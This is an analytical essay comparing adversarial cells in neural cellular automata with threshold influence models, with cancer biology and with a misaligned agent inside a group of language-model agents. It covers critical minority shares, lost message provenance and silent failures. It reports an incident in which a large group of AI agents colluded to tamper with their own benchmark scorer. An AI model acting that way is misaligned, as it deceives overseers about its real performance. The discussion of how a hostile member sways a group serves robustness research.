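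Even with random placement, the critical share depends on the size of the grid as well as the rule. Hartarsky and Morris (2018), in *The second term for two-neighbour bootstrap percolation in two dimensions*, analyse a grid where a cell flips once two of its four nearest neighbours have flipped. On an n × n grid, the critical share is roughly π²/(18 log n), or about 12% for n = 100 and 4% for n = 1,000,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the full formula subtracts a correction that shrinks slowly as n grows. The share falls because a larger grid is more likely to contain, by chance, a cluster that can spread. *An Improved Upper Bound for Bootstrap Percolation in All Dimensions* (2012) credits Aizenman and Lebowitz with showing that the outcome depends on such a cluster, the "critical droplet", whose width is on the order of log n.

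The greedy method also fails with fixed thresholds. At θ = 3, the first and second cells each convert only themselves, wherever they are. The third can convert the remaining 8,098, but only if the first two are in useful positions, and the greedy method may not choose those because every position for the first two scores the same. Kempe and colleagues prove that with fixed thresholds, even approximating the best set to within any useful factor is NP-hard for networks in general, though on a plain grid like this one the best set is easy to find by hand.

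Whether an attacker should cluster or scatter cells therefore depends on how many hostile neighbours are needed to change a host cell. At θ = 1, any single cell fills the grid, and the 900 spaced cells, which were useless at θ = 2, fill it in one step. The takeover experiments look more like the θ = 1 case. One invader was enough to remove the tail, and scattering invaders helped mainly when time was short. The digit attack, which often worked with one cell in a hundred, also seems to need few hostile neighbours. The red lizard looks more like a host with a high threshold.

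### Where an NCA departs from the threshold model

The comparison can only be rough, because an NCA cell's update depends on the numbers in its neighbours' states, not on how many neighbours have been converted. Two adversarial neighbours can therefore have quite different effects. An extra one can even weaken the attack in the lizard NCA, where equal states on opposite sides of a cell cancel in its perception. In both threshold models, an extra converted neighbour never weakens the attack.

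NCA cells can also flip back, as they did in most digits when the adversarial cells disappeared, so a model in which a patch only grows is a poor fit for a host that repairs itself. For example, one of the rules that Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained to resist noise shrinks a block of wrong cells through smaller and smaller pentagons.

Kempe and colleagues also have a version in which members can convert back. Each member draws a new threshold at every step, and the attacker chooses both whom to convert and when. They turn this into the original problem by making a copy of the network for each step and linking each member's copy to its neighbours' copies from the step before. A digit with 120 cells that runs for 200 steps becomes a network of 24,000 members, and an adversarial cell that signals throughout counts as 200 conversions. This version allows cells to flip back, but it still treats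 every signal as a yes or no.

The attacker may also want something other than the largest possible spread. Kempe and colleagues let some members count for more than others, so an attacker could give weight only to cells in the lizard's tail. But the weights can't be negative, so they can't penalise damage to the rest of the body, which the tailless attack must also avoid.

The most important difference from the threshold model is probably that the attacker is trained. In the threshold model, a converted member has a fixed influence, and the only choice is where to put it. Gradient descent can instead find a signal that lets one hostile neighbour change a host cell, where a cruder signal would have needed four. Training in effect lowers θ, so the threshold depends on both the host and the attacker. If a host seems to need many hostile neighbours, the adversarial rule may just have been badly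 trained.

### Random positions in the experiments

The 2021 and 2022 attack experiments all placed the adversarial cells at random. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* left the search for the best positions to future work, and no later study appears to have done it for an NCA.

Studies of other networks suggest the search would be worthwhile. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018), some members of a network try to prevent the others from agreeing. Greedily placed adversaries were highly effective, even when trusted members had taken the best positions first. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) studies machines that train a model together without a central server. It uses random placement, the only kind tried in the NCA experiments, merely as a baseline for attacks that take the network's layout into account.

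The closest work on a learned network is *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021). A graph neural network labels each node in a graph using information from the node's neighbours. The attacker may alter a limited number of nodes, none with too many links, and adds the same fixed change to each one's input. Under a simplifying assumption, choosing the nodes that cause the most wrong labels is a case of influence maximisation. An adversarial NCA cell is harder to analyse because it keeps changing its signal in response to the host.

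Indirect evidence suggests that position matters in NCAs too. In *MetaLearnNCA*, adding a second circle of noise greatly increased the variation between runs. Some of that variation may come from where the circles landed, though the runs could also have differed in what they had learned. In Singh's model, the minority with a different signal code can be scattered or grouped in one block, so comparing the two arrangements with the minority share held constant would test the effect of clustering directly.

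For the digits, a search would take little computation. A digit with 120 living cells has only 120 positions for a single adversarial cell, so a program could try them all and count how many host cells output "eight" after 200 steps. With ten adversarial cells there are about 116 trillion possible sets, but the greedy method would need only 1,155 trials (120 + 119 + … + 111), each repeated a few times if the updates are random. Junctions between strokes seem likely to be the best positions, since a false signal there can travel in several directions at once.

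The positions found this way would be best only for a rule trained on random positions. A rule trained at one spot could specialise in the host states around it, and the best spot might then change, so a thorough search would have to alternate between moving the cells and retraining their rule.

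## The comparison with cancer

Cancer researchers also ask how few cells can redirect a whole body. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and a co-author of both attack papers, argues that cancer is partly a failure of the signals that keep cells working on a common body. If he is right, an NCA under attack might be a simple model of the disease. The attacks fit much less well with the more common account, in which cancer starts with mutated cells that outgrow their neighbours.

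### Cells that lose contact with the body's plan

*Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes the cells of a body as a collective that steers towards a goal, a normal anatomy. A goal here is a setpoint, a state that a system restores after a disturbance, as a thermostat restores a temperature. A single-celled organism has small-scale setpoints, such as its internal acidity, but cells joined in a tissue can have much larger ones. For example, a salamander that loses a leg grows a new one and then stops, much as the lizard NCA regrows its tail.

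On this view, the tissue stores its large-scale setpoints in an electrical and chemical network among the cells. A cell that disconnects from the network keeps only setpoints on the scale of a single cell, like those of its distant ancestors. It then exploits the rest of the body as its environment. Moreddu and Levin call the scale of a system's setpoints its "cognitive light cone" and say that it shrinks drastically in cancer.

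The electrical part of the network depends on membrane voltage, the difference in voltage between the inside of a cell and its surroundings. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* (Sheth and Esfandiari, 2022) gives −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 millivolts for breast cancer cells from patients. A cell is depolarised when its voltage moves towards zero and hyperpolarised when it becomes more negative. Neighbouring cells can equalise their voltages through gap junctions, tiny channels that connect their interiors. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* describes these junctions as a way to create areas of equal voltage.

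Two cells with the same genes, active to the same degree, can still have different voltages. In NCA terms, voltage is therefore part of a cell's state, while the genes are closer to the weights.

### Frog embryos with altered voltage

Levin's group tested these ideas in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Some cells scattered through the embryo have a chloride channel that the drug ivermectin opens. The fluid around the embryo contains less chloride than the cells do, so when the channel opens, negatively charged chloride flows out and the cells depolarise. Melanocytes, the pigment cells, then multiply too much, grow long branches and invade the brain and blood vessels. *Beyond Neurons* stresses that these melanocytes are genetically normal, in embryos that received no carcinogen, DNA damage or cancer gene. The group calls the depolarised cells "instructor cells" because they change the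 behaviour of other cells.

In *Resting potential, oncogene-induced tumorigenesis, and metastasis*, Lobikin, Chernet and colleagues (2012) found that depolarising very few instructor cells was enough to convert melanocytes. The effect also works over long distances, since depolarising cells in the head can convert melanocytes in the tail.

In *Selective depolarization of transmembrane potential alters muscle patterning and muscle cell localization* (2015), Lobikin, Paré and colleagues tested which instructor cells matter. They put an extra-sensitive version of the channel into either muscle or nerve cells, then used a dose of ivermectin too low to affect the natural channels.

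| Depolarised cells | Embryos with converted melanocytes | Same added channel, no drug |
|---|---|---|
| All instructor cells | 95.7% | – |
| Muscle only | 83.3% of 168 | 2.7% of 111 |
| Nerve only | 36.6% of 164 | 0.8% of 125 |

Targeting muscle was much more effective than targeting nerve at the channel levels the researchers achieved, so which cells an intervention reaches seems to matter in the frog, as it probably does in an NCA. But these are percentages of embryos, so they aren't comparable with the 1% of cells in the digit attack.

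Serotonin carries the signal, and blocking the transporter that moves it across cell membranes prevents the conversion. Normally each tadpole converts completely or not at all, which *Collective intelligence* presents as a collective decision by its tissues. A chemical that reaches the whole body could be a simpler explanation for this uniformity. *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* describes exceptions among tadpoles treated with a modified gene regulator and two drugs that interfere with serotonin signalling. In these tadpoles, the melanocytes around one eye converted while those around the other stayed normal.

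These experiments measure the spread and shape of pigment cells, not tumour growth. In an article summarised by the University of Pittsburgh (2015), Xing and Lee commented on a later study of the same response and described the response as "reminiscent of neoplastic progression in melanoma", which seems about right.

Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, instead tried to suppress tumours from a distance. They injected one cell of each 16-cell embryo with RNA for a cancer gene. Up to half of such embryos develop tumour-like growths, whose cells divide faster than normal and are short of oxygen. In some embryos, they also injected a distant cell with RNA for a potassium channel that hyperpolarises cells.

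The distant channel reduced the share of embryos with growths by 29% for one cancer gene, *Gli1*, and by either 35% or 39% for another, *Xrel3* (the paper gives both figures). These reductions are relative, so if 50 embryos in 100 would have developed a growth, a 35% reduction leaves about 32. Embryos without growths still contained the cancer protein, so the treatment hadn't simply removed it.

Extra chloride in the water reduced growths from a third cancer gene, *KRAS*, by 37.5%. The chloride reaches the whole embryo, so this result is weaker evidence of a long-range effect. But a defective chloride channel in cells away from the cancer gene cancelled the benefit, which supports such an effect.

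How the hyperpolarised cells affect tumour growth is less certain. Chernet and Levin propose that bacteria producing butyrate, a chemical that can slow cell division, gather near the future tumour instead of near the hyperpolarised cells. Antibiotics against such bacteria made growths about 26 to 32% more common, which fits the proposal, but the researchers could not track butyrate inside the embryo and did not test mammals.

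If the proposal is right, the distant cells affect tumours by changing the supply of a growth-slowing chemical, and the tumour cells wouldn't need to recover any information about the body's shape. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distant tissue affects tumours, but much weaker evidence that cancer cells have lost contact with a stored body plan.

### Tumours as cheating cell lines

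In the rival account, a single cell accumulates several DNA mutations that help its descendants multiply. Sheth and Esfandiari say this account has prevailed for more than sixty years. Its evolutionary version treats the body as a group of cooperating cells that limit their own division, die when they are badly damaged and leave enough food and oxygen for others. A mutated cell that breaks these rules is a cheat because it benefits from the cooperation of other cells without contributing.

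Cheating cells can spread because cells compete inside the body. Suppose a mutation gives a cell line 5% more surviving descendants per generation than its neighbours. After 200 generations, the line will have grown about 17,000 times as much as theirs (1.05²⁰⁰). A population that large has many chances to mutate again, and any mutation that speeds up growth spreads in the same way. A cell can keep dividing even when the body correctly signals it to stop, because a mutation has broken its response.

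This account explains why some cancers run in families and why drugs aimed at particular genes can work. It also explains how tumours become resistant to treatment, since the drug kills the susceptible lines and leaves the others to grow. It is less able to explain carcinogens that don't alter DNA and tumours in which researchers have found no mutations. Sheth and Esfandiari cite both as evidence for the tissue organisation field theory, a 1999 proposal that cancer begins with disrupted interactions between cells. *A computational model of organism development and carcinogenesis* goes further and suggests that mutations may be a consequence of cancer instead of its cause.

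In both Levin's account and the cheating account, cancer cells grow at the expense of a body they once helped to maintain. Moreddu and Levin also accept that mutation and selection let tumours adapt quickly. A mutation can alter a cell's voltage, and an altered voltage can make a cell more susceptible to a cancer gene. *Cancer*, a review of the bioelectric evidence, treats abnormal voltage as a result of cancer signalling and, in some contexts, also as a cause of malignant behaviour. Chernet and Levin's experiment fits both accounts, because a cancer gene started the growths and the voltage of distant cells affected how many developed.

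The melanocytes are better evidence for Levin's view. They changed in many parts of the body at once, without a mutation, and a single line of cheating cells can't explain that. But the result comes from embryos, whose melanocytes already migrate during normal development, and it doesn't show that signals alone can start a lasting tumour in an adult. Depolarisation also occurs outside cancer. According to *The electrical tumor microenvironment*, healthy dividing cells and stem-like cells have voltages in the same range as most cancer cells, so a depolarised cell may just be ready to divide.

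A more decisive experiment would restore normal signals around an established tumour without repairing its mutations. The cells should resume their normal function in the tissue if lost signals are the main problem, but keep growing if their mutations make them unresponsive. *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* reports a step towards this, in which light-controlled channels removed tumour-like growths that had already formed in frog embryos. A growth can also disappear because its cells die, so the test would have to follow individual cells and check whether they still carried the cancer gene.

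### Machines modelled on tumours

Moreddu and Levin also want engineers to learn from cancer. Their paper is a proposal based on the fact that tumours survive even though the body attacks them. They match five abilities of tumours with possible uses in computing, and name a risk for each.

| What tumours do | Possible use in machines | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to new sites | Nodes form temporary networks when a central server fails | Tasks multiply without control |
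| Recruit blood vessels | An overloaded device takes power or computing time from others | It drains the other devices |
| Reprogram nearby tissue | Subsystems influence one another directly | Unwanted effects on other subsystems |
| Evade the immune system | Security software keeps changing its appearance | Malicious software uses the same disguise |
| Mutate rapidly | A program changes its own settings while running | Changes accumulate and make it unstable |

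In the proposal's example of mutation, a translation network makes random changes to itself and keeps only those that improve its accuracy. The example leaves out what makes a tumour harmful, which is selection for changes that help a cell line multiply, whatever they do to the body. A translation program that kept every change that produced more copies of itself would be much closer to cancer, and probably useless for translating. The proposal uses a tumour's methods to pursue a goal chosen by an engineer, and the NCA attacks do much the same.

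Moreddu and Levin also claim that today's robots and computers can't develop anything like cancer, because their parts are passive and have no goals of their own. An NCA looks like a partial exception, since no central program directs its cells. But an NCA cell has no single-celled ancestor, so it has no earlier way of life or smaller setpoint to return to. Training shaped its rule for the whole picture from the start. If the cell lost contact with its neighbours, it would apply the same rule to unfamiliar inputs, and might die or grow.

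### How far the attacks resemble a tumour

The most obvious similarity is that a few cells can change many. The frog's instructor cells have normal genes but an altered voltage, whereas adversarial cells run different weights. The closest NCA experiment would be to perturb the states of only a few cells, which neither attack paper tried. Serotonin can also act far from the cells that release it, while a false "eight" has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

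Long-range influence isn't specific to cancer. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* gives the example of an injury to one leg that changes the ionic properties of cells in the opposite leg. The better parallel is the effect of tumours on nearby cells. Cancer cells release signals that change which genes are active in the healthy cells around them, and connective-tissue cells that receive these signals can start to release growth factors. As in the digit attack, the healthy cells keep their own instructions but behave differently because their surroundings have changed.

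In the takeover experiments of Cavuoti and colleagues, host cells also die, which makes room for the invaders. The outcome resembles a tumour displacing healthy tissue, but the invaders displaced the host only after training penalised host survival. In a tumour, the ability to kill neighbours would spread only if it left more room or food for the killer cell's descendants.

Immune evasion also has a counterpart, since host cells can't easily distinguish an invader from one of their own. But the researchers built this resemblance into the model, which has no immune system, whereas a tumour has to evolve ways to evade one.

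The lizard that grew without limit at negative k resembles cancer less than its creators' comparison suggests. Every cell received the same matrix, so no group of cells broke away or gained at the expense of the rest. A hormone disorder that makes the whole body overgrow would be a closer comparison.

The growths that appear between crowded organisms fit Levin's account best, although they involve no adversarial cells. The cheating account does not apply because there is no mutated cell line, and the only unusual factor is the signals from a second body. However, these growths start to form new organisms, so their cells still follow the body's plan but begin it in the wrong place.

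The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that adversarial cells don't arise by mutation and selection. Their weights don't mutate as they spread, and no invading line competes with another. Training rewards them for producing a complete red lizard or a butterfly, whereas selection in a tumour has no target anatomy. Moreddu and Levin describe a tumour as an attempt to form a multicellular body again, so tumours may have some organisation, though far less than a complete butterfly.

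This is a problem for the comparison even on Levin's account. He describes cancer cells as having setpoints that have shrunk to the scale of one cell. The invaders' setpoint is as large as the host's, and in the rescue experiments both have the same picture as their setpoint.

The closest thing to a mutation in these experiments is a small change to the host's weights, which can produce an invader. Even if random changes almost never did so, that alone wouldn't rule out a parallel with cancer, because a body has so many cells that can mutate. If each of the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body underwent one random change, and one change in a billion produced an invader, there would be about 30,000 invaders.

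An NCA could be made into a fairer model of either account. For the cheating account, each cell would carry its own copy of the weights, with a small random change whenever it filled an empty spot, and training would stop. Any lineages that then spread through the lizard and ruined it would have arisen by mutation and selection. For Levin's account, all cells would keep the host's weights, but a barrier would block the hidden channels between one patch and the rest. If that patch grew uncontrollably, it would show that losing signals is enough to cause such growth, at least in an NCA.

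### Viruses, parasites and chimeras

The digit attack looks more like a parasite than a tumour. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* mentions fungi and *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, as organisms that alter their hosts' behaviour. A parasite belongs to a separate lineage, and selection has adapted it to its host over many generations before any particular infection. Training similarly adapts the adversarial cells to their host before they enter the digit. They also have to keep signalling, and most digits recover without them. Unlike parasites, they do not reproduce, so they gain nothing from the host they control.

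A virus is a poorer match for any of the attacks. Its counterpart in an NCA would be a pattern of states, with no weights of its own, that made host cells copy it indefinitely. In most digits, the false "eight" doesn't sustain itself this way, but the digits that stay wrong might contain a pattern that does. To check, one could copy the states of a few host cells from such a digit into a healthy one and see whether the wrong answer spreads.

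The best comparison for the red lizard with 60% adversarial cells is a chimera, a body that contains cells of different genetic origin. Cavuoti and colleagues compare the earlier attack to chimeras. In the lizard, two kinds of cell with different rules share one body and jointly determine its appearance. The comparison also fits the coherent target, since the cells of a living chimera can build a single working body. It fits less well on stability, because the red lizard broke down in longer runs.

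The automaton is a chimera at the start of the takeover but has only one kind of cell by the end. The spread from a small patch resembles the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which pass from one animal to another as living cells. Unlike those tumours, which destroy the face, the adversarial cells build a finished picture.

When the invaders preserve a decaying pattern, a bone-marrow transplant is a much better comparison than cancer. Donor cells replace the patient's blood-forming cells and do the same job, usually after doctors have destroyed much of the old marrow to make room. Unlike the exploding firework, the butterfly makes room for the invaders as it vanishes.

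## The comparison with a misaligned member of a group of AI agents

Adversarial cells can be compared to a member of a group of AI agents that has an objective the others don't share. Each agent is usually a language model that receives messages, keeps some memory and acts. The deviant member can't change the others' weights or instructions. It can only send signals that they accept, and their normal responses to those signals change what the whole group does.

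This analogy is mostly implicit in the literature. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* relates its results to swarm robotics and to systems nested inside larger ones, but not to language models. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, treats a small frozen language model as a cell and cites NCAs as a forerunner, but studies voting and memory rather than hostile members. Moreddu and Levin claim that machines can't develop anything like cancer, but this is harder to defend for a language-model agent, which can follow instructions of its own. Nobody seems to have compared an adversarial NCA cell with a misaligned language-model agent in detail.

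### Merging erases the source of a message

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* raises a design problem that also applies to groups of AI agents. Merging signals hides where each one came from, so merging them more flexibly makes them harder to check.

Suppose one agent reads ten reports, one of them false, and sends a summary to a second agent, which uses it in a plan for a third. The third agent can verify that the second wrote the plan, but this doesn't help, because the second agent is honest and the false claim came from a report the first agent read.

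A full record of a message's origins grows quickly. If every agent has four neighbours and the network has no short loops, a message can depend on 4 other agents after one round, 16 after two and 484 after five. Agents could instead record only the original source of each claim, but a summary often combines several claims into one judgement that has no single source.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which agents gradually give less weight to neighbours that seem adversarial, and reports that it works well. The paper studied groups in which all agents talk to each other or to one central agent, so no agent is more than two steps from the attacker. In a longer chain, an honest agent that relays a false claim might lose trust while the original source keeps it. The digit attack with 1% adversarial cells would pose this problem because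 it relied on such relaying.

### Experiments with a stubborn or faulty minority

Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose a word and score points if the words match. The agents aren't told to agree as a group, but a shared convention usually forms. Researchers can then add committed agents, which always choose a different word, and look for the critical share, the smallest proportion of committed agents that makes the others switch.

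Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, did this with small groups in which any two agents could meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, moved the game to large networks. They used tables of the probabilities with which each of four models picks a word after a given history, instead of querying a language model at every step.

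In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied beliefs instead of conventions. Each agent states how probable a claim is and revises its figure after reading another agent's. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models do this, used the results to simulate large groups, and held some agents at 95% belief throughout. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave small teams jobs such as writing code or translating, and made one member introduce errors without the others knowing.

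| Study | Group size | Minority | Who interacts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | 24 or 48 | 2% to 67% needed | Any pair | Everyone switches at the critical share; below it, both words persist |
| Passaro and colleagues | 10,000 | Median needed: 3% if best connected, 16% at random, 35% if least connected | A network with a few highly connected agents | The group switches in at least half of runs |
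| Dhayalkar | 10,000 | Up to 10% | 27 networks of varying density | Average belief moves by at most 0.15; agreement becomes rarer |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 5 | One member | Chain, flat team or hierarchy | Performance falls by 23.7%, 10.5% and 5.5% respectively |

### How large the minority has to be

In a group of 48 language models, a single agent, or 2% of the group, can be enough, just as a very small share was often enough in the digits. But Ashery and colleagues also found a case that needed a 67% majority.

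The share of agents needed to replace one word with another depends on the model and on the two words. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect tipping* that, in populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took over 63%. The difficulty of changing the lizard also depended on the target, since adversarial cells could remove its tail more easily than they could change its colour.

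An agent's position in the network also matters, but Passaro and colleagues found that it made much less difference when connections were more even. The medians on that network were 6% for the best-connected agents, 13% for random ones and 15% for the least connected. Connections in an NCA grid are even more uniform, so the large advantage of well-connected agents has no obvious counterpart there.

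Restricting who can talk to whom doesn't reliably protect a group. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the median share of agents needed to displace the favoured word fell from 29% when everyone could meet to 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the same restriction raised the share from 24% to 31%.

Dhayalkar's finding that 10% stubborn agents barely move the average is compatible with Passaro and colleagues' results. Many of their populations would also hold at 10%, since the median share needed to flip a population was 16% under random placement. The tasks also differ, because agents in the naming game gain by matching each other, whereas Dhayalkar's models drift towards belief or disbelief in a claim largely because of their own biases.

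Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a group without capturing it. Some of the apparent fragmentation may come from the measure of agreement, which requires the standard deviation of beliefs to fall below 0.12. If 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree on 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so the run counts as disagreement even though every ordinary agent agrees. The measure probably can't explain everything, because on true claims the beliefs of Llama's groups ended high, close to those of the stubborn agents, and yet the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 100% to zero.

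### Whether the group recovers

Most digits returned to the right answer once the adversarial cells were gone, but a group of agents often doesn't return to its old convention. Flint and colleagues found that once the group has enough momentum toward a new convention, the agents committed to it can often stop and the others will complete the switch.

This is probably because digit cells can still read their pixels, whereas agents in the naming game remember only their last few rounds (three in this study). After a complete switch, those memories contain only successes with the new word, so the group has no record of the old word and no reason to prefer it. One could test this by giving agents a lasting outside reason to favour the original word, then removing the minority and checking whether the remaining agents return to it.

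Teams with a real task do have something to check messages against. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge the messages they received and added another agent to review and correct them. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems tested, with the faulty member still present.

It is less clear which team structure makes such checking easiest. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies were the most resilient, but *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the opposite when communication is faulty. Flat teams still succeeded at 53.0% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies each succeeded at about 3%.

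In both studies, the stronger design gives some agent a second route to the information, which is probably a more important difference than whether the design is labeled hierarchical or flat. Huang and colleagues attribute their hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the flat team has an extra direct path through which evidence can bypass the fault.

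A second route doesn't catch everything, though. In the runs of *When Messages Go Wrong* with complete detection data, 32.1% of flat runs failed, and 51.6% of those failures were silent, meaning undetected. Among chain runs, 94.6% failed, and 18.6% of those failures were silent. Silent failures therefore made up about 17% of flat runs and 18% of chain runs. The flat structure mainly prevented failures that the chain would have detected, whereas a misaligned member would presumably try to cause silent ones.

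### Readiness to update

One explanation for the weakness of the digit host is that its cells must always be ready to change their answer. Abedini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language-model agents, using the Friedkin–Johnsen model from social science. In a simplified version, each agent updates its belief as follows:

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × average belief of the others

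The stubbornness γ runs from 0 to 1. In both of the following cases, ten agents all hear one another. In the first, nine honest agents start at 0 and an attacker stays at 1. In the second, all ten are honest, and five start at 0 and five at 1.

| Stubbornness γ of honest agents | Where they end up with one attacker | Remaining gap between two honest camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
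| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Fully agreeable agents reach consensus, but one attacker eventually captures them completely. More stubborn agents resist the attacker but also fail to settle honest disagreements. Adding honest agents limits the attacker's influence if they are at least slightly stubborn. With 99 honest agents and stubbornness γ = 0.1, the attacker moves them to only 0.08. At γ = 0, extra agents only delay the capture.

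Agreeable agents can go wrong without any attacker. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), groups of very pliable agents started with an average opinion of 0.50. Groups built on two of the four models settled at 0.50 and 0.44, but groups built on the other two settled at 0.15 and 0.01. Those two models tended to misread messages in one direction, and the errors accumulated because the agents believed whatever they heard.

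These results make the explanation for the digits more plausible but don't confirm it, because nobody has varied readiness to update in an NCA while keeping everything else the same. Readiness may also depend on an agent's recent history. In Ashery and colleagues' early rounds, agents running Llama 3.1 switched words 97.3% of the time after a first failure, but they were hard to persuade when their memory was full of successes with a favoured word.

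### Trained cells and untrained agents

The adversarial cells were trained against one frozen host, whereas a committed agent in the naming game just repeats a word. The NCA experiments are therefore closer to a worst case for the host than the language-model experiments, whose dissenters are persistent but crude. A more capable member might still sway a group that resists such dissenters when they make up 10% of it. Unlike the frozen host, a real group also has operators who can change its models or instructions once they notice a problem.

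Host cells are also much simpler than agents. They have no goals beyond what training built into their one small rule, and they can't reason about who is sending a signal or why. A language model can ask for evidence or distrust a speaker. It can also move away from another agent's view, as it did in between 5 and 24% of updates in Dhayalkar's measurements, depending on the model. Changing only the wording of the messages could also shift a group's final belief considerably.

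However, the naming-game experiments make little use of these abilities. Ashery and colleagues didn't tell agents who their partners were, and Flint and colleagues didn't reveal which agents were committed. The agents couldn't learn to distrust a particular partner, so the studies don't show how well language models would resist a member they could identify.

The groups do resemble an NCA in one important way: all members of a group usually run the same model, so a message that misleads one may well mislead the rest. Shared weights can also lead the whole group astray together, a danger that the comparison with one bad member leaves out. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scorer of their own benchmark. Their account doesn't mention a hostile minority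 among the agents.

### The case for and against toy systems

The main argument for studying such simple systems is that researchers can control them. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) defends simple models by arguing that researchers can interpret every mechanism and remove any parameter to see what changes, while social simulations with language models remain unreliable. In the digit attack, for example, counting neighbours is enough to show that host cells relayed the false answer. It is much harder to determine whether agents relayed a false answer when they exchange long messages and use outside tools.

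Ferreira makes a related case for using the same agent design across studies. If researchers redesign the agents each time, they can't tell whether a result comes from the agents or from how they connect. The large naming-game simulations already keep the design fixed. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent has at most 1,365 possible histories, so its behaviour fits in a table of that length. A population of such agents is close to a cellular automaton with a random rule, except that it runs on an irregular network. An NCA may therefore be a fair model of these simulations, though partly because the simulations leave out much of what language models can do.

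Ferreira also identifies a serious problem with extending the comparison from cells to agents. A cell in the Game of Life can do nothing useful alone, so anything the grid achieves comes from interaction between cells, but a language model can solve tasks and make mistakes by itself. When a group of models fails, researchers have to separate the effect of a bad member from errors the others would have made anyway, for example by running the same group without that member.

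The strongest argument against using NCAs to estimate risk is that language models differ so much from one another. In one study, the critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67% across four models playing the same game, and one of those models sometimes abandoned a convention with no committed agents. If one language model is such a poor guide to another, we can't estimate the critical share for either from a grid of cells with a few thousand weights.
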